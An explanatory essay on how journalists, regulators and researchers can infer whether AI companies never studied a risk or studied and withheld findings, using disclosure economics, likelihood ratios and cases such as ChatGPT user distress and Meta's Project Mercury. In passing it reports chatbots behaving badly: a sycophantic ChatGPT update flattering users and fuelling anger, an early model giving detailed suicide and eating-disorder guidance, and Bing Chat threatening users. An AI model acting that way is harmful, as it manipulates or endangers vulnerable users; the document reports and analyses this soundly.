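# How outsiders can tell risks that AI companies never studied from risks they studied and suppressed

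## The two patterns and how evidence can separate them

AI companies choose how much of their research on the risks of their own products to publish. When a company has published nothing about a particular risk, its staff may never have investigated it, or they may have investigated it and the company withheld the findings. Journalists, regulators, courts and independent researchers usually have to judge which happened without seeing the company's files. They rely instead on indirect signs, such as job advertisements, gaps in the company's publication record, the closure of a research team or testimony from a former employee. Such a sign is useful, and counts as a signature, if it appears more often in one case than in the other.

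### One silent topic

In early 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had published no figure for how many of its users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent in their conversations. The company may never have studied the question, or it may have studied it and suppressed the results.

In one pattern, nobody at the company had measured the harm. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. In March 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received several puzzling emails from users who felt that the chatbot understood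 them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

In the other pattern, the company already knew about the risk. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Colleagues argued in memos and on Slack about the wider problem of emotionally vulnerable users. Krueger told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

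In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

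Each story is partly right, because they concern different questions. In 2020, an employee tested whether the model gave dangerous answers to a distressed person. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined whether heavy users fared worse, using survey responses from more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. They found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. But as far as the interviews show, by the spring of 2025 nobody had tried to find out how many users were in distress in a given week. Saying that a company "studied" or "never studied" a risk therefore means little without specifying the question.

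### Five states behind the same silence

Even for one specific question, there are more possibilities than "never looked" and "looked and hid it." Proctor (2008), in *Agnotology*, a collection on how ignorance comes about, lists "deliberate or inadvertent neglect," "secrecy and suppression," and document destruction as separate mechanisms. For research inside a company, five states are worth distinguishing.

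| State | What happened inside the company | What the company holds |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected | Nobody thought of studying the question, or nobody got round to it | Nothing |
| Avoided | Staff considered a study, and the company chose not to do it because of what it might show | Nothing |
| Stopped | Research began and ended early | Partial results |
| Suppressed | The company has a result and keeps it from the public because it is unwelcome | A result |
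| Withheld for another reason | The company keeps a result back for security, privacy, trade secrecy, weak methods or lack of time to write it up | A result |

In the neglected and avoided states the risk is unstudied.

Neglect is easy to underrate as an explanation for why a risk went unstudied. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) examined how developers think about the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The developers had little specific guidance and relied on their own judgement. They were fairly good at spotting risks tied to the product's intended use but worse at anticipating broader harms to society. For 8 of 35 product teams, people were still arguing over what an agent could realistically do, which makes it hard to agree on what risks to study.

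Neglect is not always clear-cut, as a case described by OpenAI shows. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Three days later the company began to roll the update back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that staff had discussed the risk for a while and that research on related problems such as emotional reliance was under way, but that no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users in a small trial liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022. "Neglected" is the closest label for this case, but it fits imperfectly, because the testers' check was a kind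 of research that could have revealed the problem and partly did.

American tort law can give companies a motive to avoid studying their products' risks. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, starts from the rule that an injured person must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause the injury. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research. If it does none, the plaintiff probably has no case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does some and finds a hazard, it has produced the plaintiff's evidence, which Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge". Wagner connects these incentives with the absence of toxicity research on more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art testing, and a manufacturer can be liable for what it should have known, but Wagner considers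 both rules too unpredictable to make testing the safer choice. The argument applies much more to latent harms, such as a cancer that appears decades after exposure, than to harms that appear at once. Among the harms AI products can cause, slow effects such as growing dependence are closer to the latent kind, while a harm documented in a single chat transcript is closer to the immediate kind.

Avoidance differs from neglect in state of mind, which courts have had to define. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case (text on FindLaw), the US Supreme Court set out two requirements for "willful blindness": the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The defendant had copied a deep fryer bought in Hong Kong, which had no US patent markings, and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning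 the copying. The court distinguished willful blindness from recklessness, which is knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, which is failing to know of a risk one should have known about. A company that never thought about a risk is at worst negligent in this sense. To show avoidance, an outsider needs evidence that someone suspected the answer and acted to avoid learning it.

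The classic examples of suppressed findings come from older industries. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice lung disease because their own employees fell ill, and Exxon, which produced strong evidence of climate change in the late 1970s. The companies could not have fixed these problems and kept their profits, and they did not disclose what they had found. Abandoned studies leave less evidence than suppressed findings. The paper warns journal editors about projects in which company scientists get a "first look" at results and can quietly change course or abandon the work.

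A company can also have a good reason for withholding a figure. OpenAI cautions that conversations about psychosis or suicide are so rare that small differences in measurement change the reported figures substantially. In a hypothetical example, 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them, or 630. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it adds about 1,000 false alarms, and the raw count is more than twice the true one. A research team could reasonably refuse to publish that count, but it could also use the same argument as a pretext, and outsiders would see the same refusal in both cases.

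A two-way split between unstudied and suppressed risks classifies avoided research as innocent oversight, although the motive may be the same as for suppression. It also counts a half-validated estimate as concealment and has no category for a study that stopped in the middle.

### Two separate questions

Outsiders can avoid much of the confusion by first asking whether a study existed and then, if it did, whether the company withheld it because of its result.

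A recruitment notice for study participants, or a former employee's memory of the data, can help show whether there was a study, but is almost no help in explaining why the public never saw it. That requires evidence about the decision not to release it: who made it, whether it came before or after the results, what reasons people gave at the time, and whether the company released favourable results from the same programme.

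Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example in which even the first question remains unanswered. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts. Hate speech had been a problem on Facebook since its beginnings, so one would expect earlier attempts to reduce it, including some that failed. Yet Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on an intervention that did not work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was the company's first attempt or the first with a good result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the latter is more likely. That is a reasonable guess about human and corporate behaviour, but it relies on the absence of published failures, which is itself what needs explaining.

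The two patterns need different remedies. If a risk was never studied, the company or somebody else needs to research it. Demanding that the company release its files will produce nothing, and the public may mistake the lack of findings for evidence that the product is safe. When a company has suppressed a finding, the remedy is disclosure, and commissioning a new study would waste years on a question already answered.

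Legal liability may also depend on this distinction. US chemicals law has an unusually clear rule in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk. EPA guidance takes "immediately" to mean within 30 days. The duty begins when the company obtains the information, whatever its reason for not reporting it, so a company can breach the rule by holding back a result for lack of time as well as by suppressing it. A company with no information has nothing to report, and Wagner observes that a manufacturer who has avoided looking for harms will probably escape the regulators as well.

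The two remedies can also work against each other. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that governments might require companies to release internal research after a set period if there is evidence of suppression, but they concede that this could discourage companies from doing the research at all. Risks that companies would have studied and suppressed would then go unstudied. As a fallback, they propose requiring companies to disclose which experiments they have run, even without the results. Outsiders would then know whether a study existed, though they could still dispute why the company withheld it.

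### How much a signature is worth

A signature's strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when a study exists than when none does. Forensic scientists use this ratio for fingerprints and fibres. NIST, the US standards institute, has quoted a European guideline under which experts assess how strongly the findings support one proposition over another, without giving an opinion on the propositions themselves. The court must combine that assessment with the other evidence.

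To combine it, one starts from the base rate, the chance that a study exists before anyone examines the particular case, and expresses it as odds. Then:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that a company has studied a risk on which it has published nothing, and that a certain signature appears in 60% of cases where a study exists and 20% of cases where none does. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds that a study exists start at 40 to 60, or two-thirds. Finding the signature multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 2 to 1, or a chance of about 67%.

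Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 silent topics, 40 were studied, and 24 of those show the signature. The other 60 were never studied, but 12 of those also show it. So 36 topics show the signature, and 24 of them, or 67%, were studied.

The base rate matters as much as the signature. If only 10% of silent topics had a study behind them, the same signature would raise the chance of a study to just 25%. Not finding the signature lowers that chance. In the original example, it falls from 40% to 25%, because 16 studied topics and 48 unstudied ones lack the signature. Silence can itself be a signature, and economists have a formal theory of this.

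The 67% applies only to the first question. If half of all unpublished studies stayed unpublished because of their results (another invented figure), the chance of a suppressed finding in this example would be about 33%, up from 20% but still less likely than not. Only evidence that is more common with suppression than with innocent withholding can raise that 50%.

In real cases, nobody knows the 60% and the 20% precisely. The best source is companies whose files later became public, but they are an unrepresentative sample, since files tend to become public when they contain something incriminating. The second figure is harder to estimate because it requires knowing how often companies that had done no study showed the same sign, and whistleblowers rarely come forward when they have no documents to reveal.

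### Signatures that share a cause

A second signature strengthens the evidence only if it adds something that the first did not already imply. Suppose several safety researchers leave a company, which then publishes far fewer papers on a topic. The departures may partly explain the drop in papers, so treating the two signatures as independent could overstate the evidence. If each has a likelihood ratio of 3, multiplying them gives 9, which would raise a 40% chance to 86%.

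But one reorganisation could have produced both. The company merges two teams, people leave, and people who have left do not write papers for their old employer. Once an observer knows about the departures, the missing papers are close to what anyone would expect, study or no study. The correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by a second ratio worked out only among cases where the departures happened:

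*joint ratio = (ratio for departures) × (ratio for fewer papers, given departures)*

Suppose that after such departures the number of papers drops in 90% of cases where a study exists and in 80% of cases where none does. The second ratio is 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1, and the chance that a study exists rises from 67% to 69%. If the number always dropped after such departures, whether or not a study existed, the second ratio would be exactly 1 and the chance would stay at 67%.

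Signs with a common cause tend to arrive together, so it is easy to mistake them for independent evidence. Five news stories about the same restructuring, for example, feel like five pieces of evidence. Outsiders can avoid this mistake by asking how surprising each new sign would be to someone who already knew about the others and believed that no study existed.

### Evidence gathered in the ordinary course of business

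Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that burying internal research may be the simplest and "least detectable" way for an industry to hold back knowledge of its own harms. The other methods they describe leave public traces. Selective funding appears in grants and acknowledgements, at least when authors disclose it. Restrictions on outside research become visible when a platform closes its data tools, as Meta did with CrowdTangle. A buried result can leave no public trace, because company scientists generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish.

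Their other main point is that technology companies may be more likely than most to find evidence of harm without looking for it. A chemical manufacturer has to commission a study to learn whether its product causes cancer, but an online platform collects data about its users simply by running, and analyses much of it to improve the product and make money. The people who moderate posts, for instance, learn what kinds of harmful posts appear and how often. If they are right, a chatbot company should be more likely to have a relevant study than Wagner's chemical industry would suggest.

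The argument is plausible, but its evidence is a set of examples. The main one is Meta, where leaked files and employees' allegations point to both withheld findings and research that lawyers discouraged. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer that such leaks probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but leaks come only from companies that have something to leak, so we can't estimate how common suppression is from a few leaks without knowing how many companies had nothing to leak. The examples do establish that a large technology company can hold detailed internal evidence of harm while the public has little.

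### Do unread logs count as a study?

It isn't obvious whether routine data collection counts as study. OpenAI had the conversations of hundreds of millions of people before it had any estimate of how many of them were in distress, so in one sense it already had the answer.

The steps between those conversations and the October 2025 figures suggest where to draw the line between unstudied and suppressed risks. OpenAI says it mapped the types of harm, measured them, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and wrote detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like. Transcripts alone contain none of this work. Anthropic did something comparable in 2026 when it ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people sought personal guidance from its chatbot, Claude. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of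 these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These percentages did not exist, and so could not be suppressed, until someone chose a definition of sycophancy and ran the classifier.

Chemicals law takes a somewhat stricter view of what information a company has. Under EPA guidance from 2003, a person obtains information when they first possess it or know of it, and this includes information that a prudent person in the same position could reasonably be expected to have. A business obtains it as soon as any officer or employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of it does. The guidance wasn't written with chat logs in mind, and applying it to them gives conflicting answers. The company plainly possesses the logs, but if no employee has read them, no employee has appreciated their significance. The prudent-person standard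 may matter most, because what a prudent company would know depends on the warnings it has received.

Logs should count as a study only once someone has used them to answer a question. A running tally that a member of staff can read is enough; a written report isn't needed. Until someone does this, the risk is unstudied, however much data the company holds. But a company with the transcripts on its servers cannot claim for long that it was unable to do the research. If it has also received a warning like the emails of March 2025 and decides not to check because of what it might find, the risk should be classed as avoided rather than neglected.

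Cases are harder to judge when software scans every message but doesn't total the results. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that some content got past the company's blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that staff were tuning the thresholds. To discover the underestimates, someone must have compared the classifier's judgements with the messages themselves. That comparison was a study of the classifier's errors, and it would not have shown how many of OpenAI's users were in distress.

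## What silence reveals: disclosure theory and laboratory experiments

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what people can infer from silence, usually in cases where a seller knows the quality of a product and buyers do not. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news, because buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst possible news. Economists call this result unravelling.

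### How silence unravels

Suppose every AI company has tested its chatbot for some harm and has a safety grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with each grade equally common. A company can publish its grade or say nothing, but it cannot publish a false one. Customers pay more for a chatbot they expect to have a higher grade.

If every company stayed silent, customers would expect the average grade, 3. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by publishing their grades, so they do. The silent companies now have grades of 1, 2 or 3, so customers expect a 2, and the companies with a 3 publish too. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so the companies with a 2 publish as well. Only the companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, so customers who have followed the reasoning assume that any silent company has a 1.

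*Module 13*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on information economics, gives the main assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, buyers can verify it, and the seller cannot make a false claim. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information and work through the steps above. If any of these assumptions fails, a company may be able to stay silent without buyers concluding that it is the worst.

Robert Verrecchia, for example, made disclosure costly in a 1983 model. Suppose quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and publishing costs a company 0.1 because rivals learn from it. A company whose quality is 0.2 is then indifferent between publishing and staying silent. If it publishes, it keeps 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If it stays silent, customers assume its quality is between 0 and 0.2 and value it at the average, which is also 0.1. Every company below 0.2 stays silent,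 but not always for the same reason. A company at 0.19 would publish if it could do so for free, while one at 0.05 would still prefer to hide.

### When outsiders do not know whether a study exists

The assumption that everyone knows the company has the facts fits AI companies worst. Ronald Dye dropped it in a 1985 paper, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the analysis. In these models, a company is informed with probability p. Otherwise it has nothing to disclose and cannot prove this.

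Let quality again lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let t be the value that outsiders place on a silent company. An informed company publishes a result above t and keeps quiet about a result below it. Silent companies are therefore a mixture. A share 1 − p of all companies are uninformed, and their average quality is ½. A further share, p × t, are informed but have results below t, and their average quality is t/2. Since t is what outsiders expect of a silent company, it must equal the average of the whole mixture:

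*t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]*

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p*

The share of all companies that stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, then simplifies to √(1 − p). Dividing the silent companies that are informed, pt, by that share gives the figure an outsider wants:

*chance that a silent company is informed = 1 − √(1 − p)*

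| Chance that a company is informed (p) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Share of companies that stay silent | Chance that a silent company is informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 100%, the threshold falls towards zero and unravelling returns. At lower values of p, companies can keep bad results hidden. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes companies that do this as riding "on the coattails" of companies that know nothing.

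In every row, the chance in the last column is lower than p. Silence makes it less likely that a study exists, because a company without a study is always silent and a company with one sometimes publishes. An informed company stays silent with probability t and an uninformed one with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio of silence in this model is t, which is always below one half.

Silence still lowers the product's expected quality, from 0.5 to 0.41 when p is 50%. If an outsider then learns that a study existed, the expected quality falls to 0.21, the average of the results between 0 and 0.41. So a maker's silence can be a reason to worry more about its product, but it doesn't prove that the maker is withholding a study.

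Signatures matter because they raise p. Suppose p is 50% and an outsider finds a signature with a likelihood ratio of 3. That raises p to 75%, and the chance that the silent company is informed rises from 29% to 50%. This assumes that the company knew outsiders would see the signature. Facing more suspicion, it would have published any result above 0.33 instead of 0.41, so its silence rules out more results. If outsiders find the signature only after the company has decided to stay silent, the threshold stays at 0.41. The odds that the company is informed are then 0.41 × 3 = 1.24, a chance of 55%.

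In these formulas, p is the probability that a company studied a risk, before accounting for its silence. The illustrative base rate of 40% used earlier already accounts for silence, because it was for risks on which a company had published nothing. It corresponds to a p of 64% in this model. Lowering the 40% because the company is silent would count the same evidence twice.

Jung and Kwon's analysis also offers a way to detect a withheld result by watching what a company publishes after bad news arrives from elsewhere. Suppose p is 50% and a company holds a result of 0.35, low enough to hide. Independent research then shows that the quality cannot be above 0.6. Outsiders now value a silent company at only 0.25, so the company benefits from publishing its result. A company that answers alarming outside research with a milder figure of its own may therefore have had that figure all along,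 or it may have begun measuring when the news broke. Comparing how quickly it answered with how long the measurement would take can help outsiders tell which happened.

### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

All these calculations assume that outsiders draw the right inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In their game, a sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing, and a receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. Receivers know that the sender always has the number, so the experiment tests the original unravelling argument rather than the version in which the sender may know nothing.

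Senders in the experiment disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. If unravelling were complete, receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw no report, and senders would gain nothing by hiding any number. An invented example shows how too little scepticism makes hiding worthwhile. Suppose senders report 3, 4 and 5 and hide 1 and 2, so the average hidden number is 1.5. If receivers guess 2, a sender with a 1 gains a point by hiding it, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing. In the experiment, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld.

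Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who judge AI companies almost never get such feedback, because the files that would show whether a particular silence hid anything rarely become public. But we can't tell from the experiment whether people are also too trusting when the sender may have no information. They might instead treat every silence as a cover-up.

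### Whether to run the test at all

So far p has been a fixed number, but companies choose whether to test, and disclosure rules affect that choice. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite considered the case of a free test in a 1985 paper. When disclosure is voluntary, a company that has not tested its product cannot prove that it hasn't, a point *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) makes about a similar problem with testing fees. Buyers see only that no score has appeared, and they may suspect a bad one. The company might as well run the free test, and unravelling then leads it to publish the result. If the law instead requires companies to publish whatever they find, and buyers trust the law to work, they take silence to mean that there was no test. A company can then remain ignorant without arousing suspicion.

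Real tests cost money. In the example with p at 50%, outsiders value an untested company at 0.41 because they suspect it of hiding something. If the company tests, it can publish a result above 0.41 and hide anything lower. This gains it (1 − 0.41)² ÷ 2, or about 0.17 on average, so it would pay up to that much for the test. Under a fully effective duty to disclose, it would pay nothing, because its average value would be 0.5 whether or not it tested.

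In Polinsky and Shavell's richer model, companies face different testing costs and adjust their prices to what they learn, so a test has some value to them even when they must publish the result. A test is always worth more to them when they can hide bad news, so more companies test under voluntary disclosure. Some of them find that their product is safer than expected and say so, but customers never hear the bad results. Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which.

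Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favoured mandatory disclosure for sellers because those who can hide bad results investigate more than is socially worthwhile. This argument is clearest when a test only shifts money between buyer and seller, as in the simple example above. It is less convincing for research that would let a company make a chatbot safer. The result also depends on buyer and seller knowing equally little before the investigation. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, when owners start with better information than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes preferable. An AI company with user complaints and millions of conversations on its servers starts with much better information than its customers.

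Wagner's argument that tort law rewards ignorance seems to conflict with the finding that the freedom to stay silent encourages testing, but the two differ on what happens to a bad result. In the economic models, a company under voluntary disclosure can hide the result permanently. In Wagner's argument, a company that expects to be sued can't count on that, because a lawsuit can expose the result and give the plaintiff the missing proof that the product causes harm.

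Polinsky and Shavell do consider liability, but they assume that courts can trace harm to the product. Wagner's argument concerns harms that courts can't trace because the manufacturer never did the research. In Polinsky and Shavell's version of negligence, courts set exactly the right standard of care in manufacturing and every company meets it, so nobody has to pay damages and the results are the same as without liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product does, whatever it knew, so ignorance doesn't protect it, and fully compensated customers have no reason to care about the risk.

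According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), when an AI company publicly admits to catastrophic risks and promises to follow safety standards, it becomes easier to argue in court that reasonable care requires those standards, and easier to sue the company if it falls short. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that companies bury the findings of investigations into cyber incidents because they fear creating evidence of negligence, and sees no reason why AI should be different. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised a similar incentive, based on reputation, in a 2021 email about the company's research on social issues.

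By contrast, *Operational Agency* (2026) cites American cases in which courts held sellers responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. It proposes going further and treating an AI developer as knowing about any risk that its training data reflects, though it concedes that courts have yet to define the limits of this idea. If judges adopted it, ignorance would be a much weaker defence, but until then the legal uncertainty that Wagner described remains.

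Punishing concealment more heavily doesn't necessarily increase disclosure. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a company that risks a fine if it hides what it has found. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also makes the company search for less information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or detection is more likely. Buyers who can expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing, which makes withholding the estimate more attractive.

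Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study companies that can be sued for failing to disclose bad news. The threat of litigation crowds out disclosures of good news, so a silent company can be a healthy one. Silence should therefore worry an outsider less where the law punishes hiding bad news and companies mostly comply. But the outsider should also ask whether the company deliberately avoided learning anything it would have to disclose.

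### Do the assumptions fit AI companies?

The simple disclosure models assume a single audience that always prefers a higher number. An AI company speaks to customers, investors, regulators, rivals and people who may sue it, and they don't all want the same thing. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, the warning was useful to the people who had to fix them, but OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

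*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses that episode to introduce a model in which a laboratory sometimes finds verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. If the laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can act on it. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it withholds the evidence more often.

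In Ding's main numerical example, 20% of projects turn up such evidence. Of the laboratories that have it, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish a warning, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. These figures imply that a silent laboratory has a 16.5% chance of holding the evidence, barely lower than the original 20%. The likelihood ratio of silence is about 0.79, compared with 0.41 in the earlier example with p at 50%. When companies have strong reasons for secrecy unrelated to embarrassment, most of those with a finding keep quiet, so silence is weak evidence of whether a finding exists.

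Silence is even weaker evidence of motive. The laboratories in Ding's model would warn the defenders if the rival couldn't hear, so their results count as withheld for another reason, not suppressed. Ding shows this by adding a confidential channel that the rival cannot observe. In the same example, reporting rises to roughly a third of the laboratories with evidence, and the chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning drops to 8%. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report now do so only in confidence. So a company that has said nothing in public may already have told the people who needed to know.

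In Ding's model the laboratory always runs the evaluation, so the results do not apply to studies that companies avoid running. Ding cites Friehe and Schulte (2026) on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure change how much companies test, and notes that mandatory rules may also change which evaluations they run.

Silence is also harder to interpret when outsiders can't verify what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used a reporting checklist called STREAM to assess what AI developers had published about their chemical and biological risk tests, and found that the level of detail varied considerably. Scores on such tests depend on the prompts, the software built around the model and the computing power used, so outsiders can do little with a score published without those details. A company gains less by publishing a reassuring result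 that outsiders can't check, so companies will stay silent about good results as well as bad ones. Omissions within published reports are ambiguous in the same way, since the comparison did not establish whether developers left out some details because they thought them unimportant or for some practical reason.

A company also has trouble proving that it never ran a study. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor can certify a company's ignorance, because an auditor might miss what the company has hidden. They allow that the state might do better, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. An AI company that truthfully says it never studied a risk may therefore be unable to convince anyone until a court or regulator becomes involved.

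Companies can also choose an easy test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design*, conclude that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner would set a higher standard. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) points out that AI developers can likewise highlight favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks. An outsider who sees a published pass may not notice that the company has said nothing about a harder version of the test.

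Independent evaluators could help with verification, but companies may admit them only on terms that limit what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers reviews in which outside evaluators share their full findings with the developer and publish anything from nothing to detailed continuing reports. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to take part, but then outsiders can't judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours, which would protect companies from some of the liability that disclosure creates.

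Unravelling also requires an audience that notices the silence. In *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) model a company whose product may have an adverse effect that some consumers have never thought of. The more such consumers there are, the less likely the company is to disclose, because a warning would alert them to the effect. Few people in 2020 would have thought to ask a chatbot company about psychosis, and its silence on the subject did it no harm.

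*Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies, and an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, did not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. The companies that experts considered most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. Most of these companies do not develop AI, and acknowledging a risk discloses much less than publishing a study of it. Still, when so many companies are silent, silence alone is weak evidence that any one of them has something to hide.

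Companies sometimes stay silent about events that they would almost certainly have investigated. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes Microsoft for never publishing a report on the technical and institutional choices behind the incident. If an outsider initially thinks it 90% likely that Microsoft examined the causes, the simple model still puts the probability at 68% after accounting for the silence. The 90% is based on the publicity and the commercial need to fix the product, and another person might reasonably choose a different figure. Even if Microsoft investigated, it could have kept the results private to protect trade secrets.

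Finally, the simple models leave out employees who leak. Suppose that p is 50% and that one in three hidden results reaches the press. If nothing has leaked, the chance that a silent company is informed falls from 29% to about 23%, because a hidden study might have come out. The company hides slightly more, withholding any result below 0.44 instead of 0.41, because outsiders think better of a silent company when nothing has leaked. An extra penalty for being caught hiding a result would make it hide less. Leaks also make testing less attractive. The company can no longer count on keeping a bad result secret, so the most it would pay for a test falls from about 0.17 to 0.13.

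## A company whose files were opened: Meta's withheld and prevented research

Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, sells virtual reality headsets and develops AI models. Leaks, Senate testimony and lawsuits have exposed an unusual amount of its internal research on harm to users, so outsiders can now compare what they could see at the time with what was in the company's files. The research deals mainly with social media and virtual reality, and very little of it is about AI models. It most closely resembles an AI company's research on harm to ordinary users, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Meta's research is a weaker guide to tests for dangerous capabilities, which a company may keep secret for security reasons.

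The fullest account comes from the plaintiffs in a lawsuit. Six US school districts sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google over harm to their students, and in November 2025 their lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) in a federal court in California. The lawyers chose which internal documents to quote, and the Meta documents were not public then, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

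### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta researchers designed an experiment, codenamed Project Mercury, to measure how the company's apps affect users' political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life. They planned to ask randomly chosen users to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as normal. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, they would combine questionnaires with the apps' own logs and data on smartphone use.

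Heavy users of Facebook may differ from light users in many ways that affect their mood, so comparing the two groups doesn't show whether Facebook caused the difference. If people are randomly assigned to stop using Facebook or continue, a later difference between the groups can be attributed to stopping. The team called the project one of the company's first causal studies of Facebook's effect on people's lives, and thought its design was much better than those of outside researchers.

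In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (measuring oneself against others), according to slides dated September 2020. Meta then halted the project before running the month-long experiment on both apps, saying that the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased what participants reported. The districts' lawyers describe the pilot without giving the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so it is hard to judge how strong the result was.

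Meta's staff disagreed about the Nielsen study. One wrote that it "does show causal impact on social comparison". Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, asked whether media coverage could really account for the whole effect.

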